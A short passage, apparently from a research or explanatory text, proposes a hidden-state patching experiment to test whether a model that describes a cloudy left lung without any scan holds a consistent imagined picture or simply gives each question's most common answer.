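Researchers could also test what a hidden state leads the model to expect when there is no image. Suppose a model describes a cloudy left lung without having been given a scan. A researcher could copy the hidden states from that run into runs with other questions, such as which side is affected or whether the heart is partly hidden. If the answers fitted the same imagined scan, and changed together when a rephrased question moved the cloudiness to the right lung, the model would have something like a false picture. If each answer was just the most common one for its question, the question's wording would explain it.
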